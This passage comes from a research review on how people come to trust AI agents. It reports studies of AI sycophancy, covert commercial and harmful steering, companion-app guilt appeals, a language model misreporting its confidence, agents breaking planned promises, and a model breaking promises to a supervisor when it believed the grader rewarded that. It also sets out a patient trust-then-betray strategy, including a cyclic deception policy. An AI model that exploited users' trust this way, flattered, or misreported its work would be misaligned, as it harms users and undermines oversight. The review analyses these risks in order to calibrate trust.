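|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +2.31 | no significant effect |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +0.60 | +1.31 |

Competence affected trust far more than warmth did, with test statistics of 290 and 20. Warmth added about the same amount of trust at every level of competence, so it did not make up for incompetence. In a separate part of the study, with 57 people, the chatbot gained trust by showing that it understood how someone felt, but not by seeming to share the feeling.

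The ratio between the two effects depends partly on how incompetent the researchers made the least competent chatbot and how cold they made the coldest one. Each participant also saw all nine versions one after another, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses only one assistant. A single trust rating also can't show whether warmth made the chatbot seem more benevolent.

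In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about vaccines. They varied how many functions it displayed and whether it explained its output, and separately measured three kinds of trust: perceptions of its ability, integrity and benevolence. Showing three functions instead of one made the assistant seem more versatile, but neither the number of functions nor the explanations had a reliable effect on any of the three.

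The table gives the strength of each relationship between participants' impressions, in standardised units, after accounting for the other impression.

| Impression of the assistant | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Like a person | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

People who found the assistant more human-like also tended to think it had their interests at heart, but they did not reliably think it more capable or more honest. This is some evidence that people distinguish benevolence from competence when they rate both on a questionnaire.

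The evidence that warmth makes a chatbot seem human comes from an experiment that varied warmth. The evidence that seeming human makes a chatbot seem benevolent is weaker, because Mao and colleagues collected all these impressions in the same survey. People who already thought the assistant was on their side may have been readier to see it as a person. Most participants did not find it very human-like, and the average rating was 2.6 out of 7.

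### When warmth changes neither trust nor reliance

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested how warmth and personalisation in an AI assistant affect a decision. They asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. The arguments were the same for everyone, but the warm assistant added greetings, praise and emojis, and the personalised one explained the arguments through the participant's own work, studies or hobbies.

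Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Warmth and personalisation made no detectable difference to these decisions and did not significantly change trust. The estimated effect on reliance through trust was −0.01 for warmth and −0.03 for personalisation in standardised units, neither reliably different from zero. Trust in the assistant's competence did predict reliance.

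The plain assistant was also the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personalisation alone reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but adding both worked roughly as well as adding neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like an attempt to persuade. Personal references may also have seemed out of place in a neutral tone.

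The study had about 100 people in each group, so it could have missed small effects. Participants had nothing at stake in the imaginary city, and they rated their trust only after deciding. There was no correct budget, so the many people who sided with the assistant were not necessarily overtrusting it.

### Flattery and agreement

An agent can also seem well-meaning by taking the user's side. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on accounts of personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

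Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, the AI either supported or criticised what they had done.

People given the supportive chatbot rated it 6% to 9% higher for moral trust, which covers integrity and goodwill, and 6% to 8% higher for performance trust, which covers capability and dependability. Being on someone's side is poor evidence of ability, so both ratings seem to reflect a general good impression. Participants called the supportive chatbot fair or objective about as often as the critical one. After the live conversations, those who had the supportive chatbot were also more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

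But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few human advisers would do that every time. Some of the difference in trust may have arisen because the critical chatbot lost people's trust by condemning them, rather than because the supportive one gained it.

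Wording also mattered in the experiment with imaginary disputes, where half the responses used the casual tone of a close friend. The published estimates suggest that agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the wording was machine-like, and hardly at all when it was friendly. A friendly tone may have kept the critical response from losing trust.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included the missing comparison, a default assistant with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed contested policies with an assistant, and in the other, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. The assistant was the default version, a version told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version or a strongly sycophantic version. People trusted the accuracy-first assistant less than the default, with average ratings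 of 3.73 and 4.26, but did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the default.

The default assistant was already fairly sycophantic. On one set of questions about users' opinions, it agreed with the user 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Users accustomed to that much agreement may notice a decrease more than an increase.

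People may also like a sycophantic assistant without thinking its advice is better. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. One study lasted three weeks, and by the end its participants were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. These findings are evidence of attachment and use more than of trust in the agent's competence.

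Flattery can also destroy trust once people recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found complaints that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." About 1.3% of the discussions described a problem with trust, but this does not measure the share of users who lost trust, because most people who stop believing a chatbot's compliments do not write about it, and those who never notice the flattery have nothing to report.

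### Does a warm manner cost accuracy?

In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues changed an assistant's tone without changing its content, but training a model to sound warmer may change both. They cite an earlier study by Ibrahim and others, which showed that training language models to display even superficial warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The study does not establish that warmth must reduce accuracy.

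Naveed and Fain's tests show that instructing an assistant to be agreeable can make it much less accurate. They asked each version of their assistant factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. These figures measure giving way under pressure rather than warmth, since an assistant can be friendly and still refuse to change a correct answer.

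Users may not experience warmth and agreement as different, however. Naveed and Fain told the accuracy-first assistant to remain respectful and helpful, yet participants rated it less respectful than all the others. If the people who judge answers during training also perceive disagreement as coldness, then rewarding warmth would also reward agreement, and a model could lose accuracy even though its developers were trying only to make it kind.

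The participants who trusted the sycophantic versions as much as the default one discussed opinions or emails and never saw the factual tests. Nothing in their conversations revealed the large difference in reliability, so it did not affect their trust.

### Which effects depend on the setting

The most dependable result is that competence raises trust. It did so in the flight simulator, with the security robot and in conversations with chatbots, and it had a larger effect than warmth wherever researchers varied both. There is also good evidence that people trust an AI less when it disagrees with them, since two research teams found this with different tasks.

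Findings on warmth are less consistent, but the two experiments that tested it may not conflict. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, trust rose when the chatbot went from minimal to medium warmth but did not rise further at maximum warmth. Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistants already scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so they may have been warm enough that adding more would not raise trust. Agreement seems to follow the same pattern, since Naveed and Fain found a penalty for withholding it but no benefit from adding more. Coldness and contradiction may reduce trust more reliably than extra warmth or agreement increases it.

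The experiments on etiquette and stated intent can't confirm that pattern. Parasuraman and Miller compared polite automation with rude automation, and Lyons, Jessup and Vo compared a benevolent robot with a self-protective one. Neither comparison shows how people would respond to a neutral machine. Politeness improved performance in the 2004 etiquette experiment, but in the 2024 one, rudeness improved it with the most capable automation. The link between human-likeness and benevolence rests on one survey about an assistant that participants saw only briefly.

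In all these experiments, researchers varied how well-meaning a machine seemed, but not whether it actually served the participant or someone else. The results can therefore show that a cue changes people's trust in a machine's benevolence, but not whether that trust is too high or too low.

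## How an agent that seems benevolent could exploit trust

A person who trusts an agent because it seems well-meaning may be wrong about whose interests it serves, and an agent with other aims could take advantage of the mistake. The argument runs:

1. Signs of goodwill are cheap. An agent can be polite, warm and attentive whatever its aims.
2. When little is at stake, a patient ill-meaning agent behaves just like a well-meaning one, so good conduct does not separate them.
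3. As people's trust grows, they check the agent less and hand over more to it.
4. An agent with other aims therefore gains most by behaving well until the stakes are high.

Here, an "ill-meaning" agent is one that aims at something other than the user's interests, whether or not it feels malice. The argument is about what such an agent would gain, and does not assume that any exist.

Romance-baiting scammers already exploit trust this way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them under coercion, and five people who had lost money to them. The scammers spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text message, then steer the victim to a fraudulent investment platform. The platform shows early gains and often lets the victim withdraw some of them. These withdrawals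 cost the scammers little and make the platform look legitimate, so the victim invests much more and cannot get it back.

### Sobel's theory of credibility

The formal version of the argument comes from an economics paper, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker can learn which only from the adviser's conduct. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate advice for a while, because each accurate report makes the next one more believable. At some point, the enemy benefits from exploiting this reputation with a lie.

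*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a related example, adapted from a model in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). A board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An abler candidate is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate shares its aims.

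A candidate with other aims gets a payoff of 3 from holding the post for a term and following their own policy, 2 from holding it for a term and following the board's policy, and 1 from following their own policy without the post. If there were only one term, the board would choose the safe candidate, because a one-in-three chance of 1 is worth less than a certain 0.5. With five terms, the prediction is quite different.

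| Term | What an abler candidate with other aims does | Board's belief that the abler candidate shares its aims | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Follows the board's policy | 33% | The abler candidate |
| 4 | Follows it half the time | 33% | The abler candidate |
| 5 | Follows their own policy | 50% if term 4 went well, otherwise 0% | Either candidate, at random, if term 4 went well; otherwise the safe one |

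Three good terms do not change the board's belief about the candidate, because either kind of candidate would have behaved well. In the fourth term, a candidate with other aims does equally well by betraying the board or by waiting. Betrayal yields 3 and then 1, while waiting yields 2 and then an even chance of 3 or 1, so both total 4 on average.

The board gets about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate, because even an ill-disposed candidate serves it faithfully for most of that time. A board that understands the game can't do worse on average than it would with the safe candidate, since it can always choose that candidate instead. Exploitation leaves people worse off on average only if they also misjudge the agent, for example by taking good conduct as stronger evidence than it is.

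Higher stakes at the end make trust harder to sustain. Suppose the fifth term matters twenty times as much to everyone. Even after four good terms, the board can then appoint the more capable candidate to the fifth only about one time in 40. If it did so more often, every candidate with other aims would behave well until the fifth term, and a clean record would again be no evidence that a candidate shares the board's aims. The board's caution also excludes most candidates who do share them.

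An agent can exploit trust repeatedly instead of waiting for a single large prize. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two thresholds. The agent tells the truth until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below the lower one, and then repeats the cycle. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8 and one failure undoes five successes, as in the illustrative step model of trust, the agent could deceive the user once in every six interactions indefinitely. This works only on people who treat a betrayal as an ordinary mistake rather than as evidence of disloyalty.

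### What ten honest acts show

The board in the example knows how a candidate with other aims would behave, but the user of an AI assistant has to guess. Suppose the user gives even odds that the assistant means well, then sees it act honestly ten times. A well-meaning assistant is always honest. If an ill-meaning one would be honest a share q of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the assistant means well = 1 ÷ (1 + q¹⁰)

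The last column of the table shows the most the user should risk losing for the chance of gaining $1, assuming a well-meaning assistant would deliver the gain and an ill-meaning one would cause the loss.

| How often an ill-meaning assistant would be honest | Probability of meaning well after ten honest acts | Largest loss worth risking for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | $1 |
| 80% of the time | 90% | $9 |
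| 50% of the time | 99.9% | about $1,000 |

If an ill-meaning assistant would in fact always be honest at these stakes, a user who assumes it would be honest only 50% of the time will accept a risk about a thousand times too large. The user has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the only mistake is the assumption about how a dishonest agent behaves. Another ten honest acts would make the error worse, raising the user's confidence that the assistant means well to 99.9999% when the correct figure would still be 50%.

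A user who is unsure how patient an ill-meaning assistant would be should be more cautious. Suppose they think that half of all ill-meaning assistants would always be honest for now and the other half would be honest 50% of the time. Ten honest acts almost rule out the less patient half, which raises the probability that the assistant means well from 50% to about 67%. Further honest acts can't raise it higher, because the patient half would be just as honest as an assistant that means well.

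An assistant's behavior when the stakes are high is better evidence of its intentions than its behavior when they are low. If a well-meaning assistant would always be honest, and an ill-meaning one would be honest only 10% of the time when it had a lot to gain by lying, a single honest act in such a situation would raise the probability that the assistant means well from 50% to 91%. But the user can get this evidence only by taking the risk they wanted to assess.

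### Serving an operator's hidden interest

An agent may act against a user's interests because it serves its operator, because it has aims of its own, or because training has taught it to please people, even if it has no plan to act against them. The evidence is strongest for agents that serve an operator, partly because an experimenter can tell an AI model to serve one.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built something close to the shopping assistant that earns commissions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with an AI model. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". In the table, detection is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants,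 with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

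The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that this harms them. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants who had talked to a persuasive assistant were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points once they learned about the sponsorship.

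Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants instructed to steer people covertly towards harmful options. The 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to either one of these assistants or a neutral one. In the personal conflicts, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after a conversation with a neutral one. For purchases, the figures were about 60% and about 30%.

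Most participants still found the manipulative assistant helpful. In the personal conflicts, 86.4% did, compared with 87.1% for the neutral assistant. A version that also had a list of psychological tactics was no more effective, but more people suspected it of an ulterior motive when making purchases (28.9% compared with 13.2%). Nothing real was at stake, so participants may have followed the advice more readily than they would with their own money.

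In both experiments, the assistants acted on their hidden aim in the first conversation and succeeded without a long build-up of trust. An operator that profits a little from each of many ordinary decisions doesn't need to wait for a large one, so patience matters less in this case than the argument suggests.

Gressel and colleagues' study of scams is the closest experiment to the full pattern. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI model. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. So an AI can build trust over several days and then get people to do something. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the experiment can't establish that the extra trust caused the extra compliance.

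Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, using a language model to play the user. In 37% of them, the app replied with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret it was about to share.

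In further experiments with 3,300 US adults, these appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The appeals also made them more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

The audit shows what the apps do but not why. A company may have deliberately written the appeals into the model's instructions, or the model may have learned them, without anyone intending it, from fiction or from training that rewarded long conversations.

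### Pursuing aims of its own

To exploit trust, an agent would have to predict how its conduct changes what people let it do. Some robots already make such predictions for benign purposes. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with a statistical model of its human partner's trust. The pair had to clear a table of objects that included plastic bottles and a wine glass, and the person could step in to stop the robot from handling any of them. The robot planned to move the bottles first and leave the glass until its partner trusted it more. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in person, this kind of planning improved the team's performance.

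Like an agent that exploits trust, the robot did well when little was at stake so that people would let it act when more was. It differed only in its goal, which was to clear the table safely, as the person also wanted. A partner who saw it handle only the bottles could not have distinguished it from a robot that meant to break the glass.

Planning around trust can become manipulative without anyone intending it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) modelled a person who does the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. The robot's best plan then included deliberately manipulating the person's trust. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected this with little loss of performance. Because the person was a mathematical model, the result shows what an optimising planner might do rather than what real people would tolerate. In *Open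 Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) state that designers can also use trust-aware models to reduce trust that an agent has not earned.

Language models can follow similar incentives set by an experimenter. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows how likely it is to succeed and reports high or low confidence to the user. Users see the agent's result only if they delegate, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by reporting low confidence and leaving the task to the user.

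In their two-period model, complete honesty is not stable. If users believed every report, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate safely. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's place, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. However, it did not manage its reputation very well. It exaggerated in nearly every situation, including some where a more patient agent would have held back, and in others it exaggerated less than would have benefited it.

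*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep their promises to each other. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In one game the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gained by ordering an expensive meal that the others helped pay for. The rate of broken promises varied widely between games, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the games with the most broken promises, agents had already planned more than 90% of the breaches in private.

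An agent that was building trust in order to exploit it would keep its promises early on and break them later. Most of the changes over time were in the opposite direction, with agents breaking fewer promises in later rounds. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second, while in other games the rates declined more gradually. In one game, though, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10% to more than 30% by the fifth round. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites research finding that when people play trust games for a fixed number of rounds, trust often builds up and then drops suddenly near the end.

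This is only weak evidence against patient exploitation by AI, because the agents could not gain a larger reward by waiting. It is also hard to call every broken promise exploitation, since one group of Llama agents regularly announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left all of them better off.

Researchers have therefore observed machines taking trust into account in their plans, exaggerating for gain and breaking promises they had planned to break. It is still an inference from these findings that an AI with its own aims would win a human user's trust over a long period in order to betray it later. In each experiment the researchers chose the goal or the payoffs, and in the language model studies the agents dealt with simulated users or with each other.

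### Trained to please, with no plan

A model can seem benevolent simply because training rewarded whatever its judges liked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores answers during training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Some copies learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and other copies learned the reverse.

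Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who had met the late version only when it believed that honesty was rewarded would have found it fairly trustworthy, but its promises would have been a poor guide to what it did under a different belief. This resembles the first row of the honest-acts table, because a model that wants to help and one that wants approval behave alike as long as helping earns approval. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measure does not distinguish the two.

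These were unreleased versions of the model, and nobody measured users' trust in them. The experiment shows that a model's good conduct can depend on its predictions of what its judges will reward. It is less clear how much this matters to users of finished products, since developers add safety training that these versions lacked.

A model that flatters users without planning to exploit them could still produce much the same pattern as a patient exploiter. For an everyday question, such as how to remove a stain, the answer that pleases the user is usually the one that helps. The two are more likely to differ when someone wants to hear that a risky investment is sound or that a quarrel was not their fault. A user could thus have months of good experience with a flattering assistant and then get bad advice on the decision that matters most. But the assistant would also flatter people in minor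 matters, so an attentive user would have more chance to notice the problem than with a patient exploiter.

### How well the premises hold up

An agent gives up almost nothing by using warm words, but it gives up more by seeming disinterested. In the book experiment, the assistant that openly pushed sponsored books raised the share of people choosing them about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance. When the assistant hid its intent, the increase was about 21 points. An agent that wants to look impartial must forgo some of the gains from bias, which partly protects users even when they suspect nothing.

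The premise that ill-meaning agents behave well at low stakes applies to patient agents, and today's models often aren't patient when experimenters give them an incentive to deceive. The agents in the repeated games frequently broke promises in the first round, and the model in *The Confidence Game* exaggerated when it would have done better to protect its reputation. If ill-meaning agents slip up this often, a long clean record is good evidence of goodwill. It would be weaker evidence if agents got better at planning ahead, and users couldn't easily tell that they had.

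Reasonable evidence shows that people check a machine less as they come to trust its competence. Whether trust in an agent's goodwill makes people easier to steer is less certain. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert steering in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people an AI assistant to use for four weeks before the experiment began. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For the next eight weeks, some of the assistants had instructions to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

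The familiar assistant's arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for the policy. A single, openly persuasive conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot shifted another group's attitudes about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of the group never came across the arguments. Those who did usually saw only a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. Yet participants whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to raise the arguments were no more persuaded than the rest. The effect was larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 compared with 0.021). This is consistent with the exploitation argument, but the difference could easily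 have arisen by chance.

Participants rated the covertly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it, although they did not report trusting it less. Velez and colleagues conclude that to have a larger effect, a company would have to have its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch. They acknowledge that they tested one restrained instruction on one topic, and that a more determined company might achieve more.

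This is good evidence against the fear that a trusted assistant can change people's politics through passing remarks. It tells us less about betrayal at a decisive moment, because the participants never entrusted the assistant with anything valuable. The results also fit those of the book experiment, because an agent has more power over a decision that users bring to it than over an opinion they already hold. Everyone who opened the shopping chat wanted help choosing a book, so the assistant had a chance to influence the choice in every conversation, whereas few people ask an assistant what to think about basic income.

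### When users can compare notes

The decision-maker in Sobel's theory learns about an adviser from how that adviser treats them, but an AI assistant may have millions of users. Suppose it acts against a user's interests once in 10,000 interactions. Someone who has used it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of having experienced this. Among a million such users, it would have happened about 100,000 times, and if one in a hundred of these cases were recognised and reported, there would be 1,000 reports. An agent or operator that stood to lose its reputation with everyone would need a much larger gain to make a betrayal worthwhile than one that risked losing a single user's trust.

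People quickly notice crude steering. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Covert persuasion also has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by comparing those answers over time. But cases like Grok's are a biased sample, because we only hear about the steering that somebody noticed.

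Reports from many users help only if they are specific. In the book experiment, 14.6% of people who talked to the assistant that hid its intent said they had noticed some bias. The published figures imply that about 12% of people who used the search page did too, so the number of complaints would barely have distinguished the two. But among participants who noticed bias, 68% of the books named by chat users were sponsored, compared with 24% of those named by search users, so a researcher who collected the names would soon have seen a pattern that no single reader could.

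Pooling reports also offers little protection against an agent that picks its victims. If it treats almost everyone well and acts against only the few people who have entrusted it with the most, the majority will truthfully report good experiences, and their reports will reassure the next victim.

Finally, people who discover a betrayal don't always leave. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated dealings with an expert who is the only source of information. The listener can threaten never to believe the expert again after a lie, but carrying out the threat would hurt them both, so they have a reason to reconcile. The expert can foresee this, which weakens the threat even when every lie is eventually discovered. Someone attached to a companion app may be in a similar position, because no other app offers the same character or remembers the same conversations.

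## Ways to bring trust back into line

Designers can deal with misplaced trust by helping people judge an agent better, or by reducing the harm when they misjudge it. Researchers have tested the first approach far more than the second, and mostly with agents whose competence, rather than aims, was in doubt.

### Lee and See's advice to designers

Lee and See first recommend designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. The two goals can conflict because features unrelated to ability also raise trust. They cite a survey of over 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a postal address and photographs of the organisation, all of which a fraudulent site can supply.

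Much of Lee and See's other advice follows the three grounds of trust. To convey performance, designers should show the automation's past results and how these depend on the situation. A driver learns more from separate figures for dry roads and heavy rain than from one average. To convey process, designers can reveal intermediate results that operators understand, or simplify the algorithm. To convey purpose, they should explain what the automation is for in terms of the user's goals. Lee and See also advise designers to test whether human-like features, such as a voice, create false expectations. They call all this guidance tentative because it rests largely on their theory.

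Some ways of calibrating trust trade performance for predictability. The best-performing automation may use algorithms that people can't follow, while a simpler system makes more errors, but people can anticipate them. Lee and See call the first more trustworthy and the second more "trustable", and suggest that the simpler system may sometimes be the better choice.

Suppose a simple system is right in 97% of ordinary cases but only 40% of foggy ones, and a fifth of all cases are foggy, so its average accuracy is 85.6%. If an operator who is right 80% of the time in fog takes over whenever it is foggy, their combined accuracy is 93.6%. A more complex system is right 92% of the time, with no pattern to its errors, so the operator leaves it on and gets 92%. The simple system gives the better result only because the operator notices fog and is more accurate in it than the system. If the operator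 were right only 60% of the time in fog, combined accuracy would fall to 89.6%. The simple system would also lose its advantage if the complex one improved to 95%, so the case for simplicity weakens as automation improves.

### Showing people when an agent may be wrong

Showing users how confident a complex system is might avoid the trade-off by giving them some warning of its errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and an AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right on similar cases. They chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every level of confidence.

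The confidence display improved the resolution of people's trust, but not the accuracy of their final answers. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI did better than participants even when its confidence was low, so rejecting its doubtful answers did not make them more accurate. A confidence score can improve decisions only if someone else does better than the AI in the cases where the AI does badly. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations of individual predictions and found no benefit, though only nine people saw them.

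*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people's final decisions were more accurate when AI models were presented as more confident than they were. This could happen if people were relying too little on a good model. But the exaggeration gives users a false picture of the model, and it would do harm wherever they already trusted the model too much.

Telling people about a system's limits had a small effect in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues. Before rating the cases, some participants learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This group differed from people who received the least information in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, but on only three of six benchmarks. There was no effect on a general trust questionnaire. The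 different introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, while the set of cases people saw explained about 31%. The study measured judgements, not decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have prevented mistakes.

Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because nobody told them which predictions were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this feedback matters. Participants discussed five difficult questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one with a record of being wrong. Without feedback,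 the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The advice to show past performance therefore works only if somebody knows the right answers. Volunteers who tried Jones and colleagues' two-option questions beforehand got only 47% right, so participants could hardly have checked the assistant's answers themselves. People often consult an AI because they don't know the answer themselves.

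Showing the evidence for an answer is another possible remedy. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a test of an interface that shows the evidence behind each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work showing that citations can instead raise trust, even when they support a claim only weakly.

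*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law school admission questions or estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but the remedies generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. People in some groups became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

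These mixed results are typical. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed the remedy's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

### Interrupting the decision

Information may work better if it arrives when someone is about to make a mistake. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could inspect the picture themselves or leave it to the drone, which was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm. A gauge always showed the drone's current reliability. People who had only the gauge inspected 15% of pictures by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm. This difference was not significant, even though inspection by hand was right about 86% of the time in the storm.

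Four other groups also received a prompt if they kept choosing the drone when a person would have done better. The most effective prompt was the message "This choice might not be a good idea." During the storm, people in that group inspected 63% of pictures by hand and distinguished potholes from undamaged road better than people who had only the gauge. Their accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% for the gauge-only group, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

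The prompt may still have improved decisions. If people who are right 86% of the time inspect 63% of pictures and leave the rest to a drone that is right half the time, their expected accuracy is about 73%. If they inspect only 22%, it is about 58%. The observed figures are close to both, so the experiment was probably too small to confirm a real improvement. Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from choices, so it is less clear whether participants revised their trust or simply obeyed the message. The method also requires the system to detect when the person would do better, and a system that can do this could hand over the inspection without waiting for the person to decide.

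Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation, and responds when the two diverge. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six observed cases of overtrust. The study had no comparison group, and the estimate of trustworthiness depended on a human observer's judgement.

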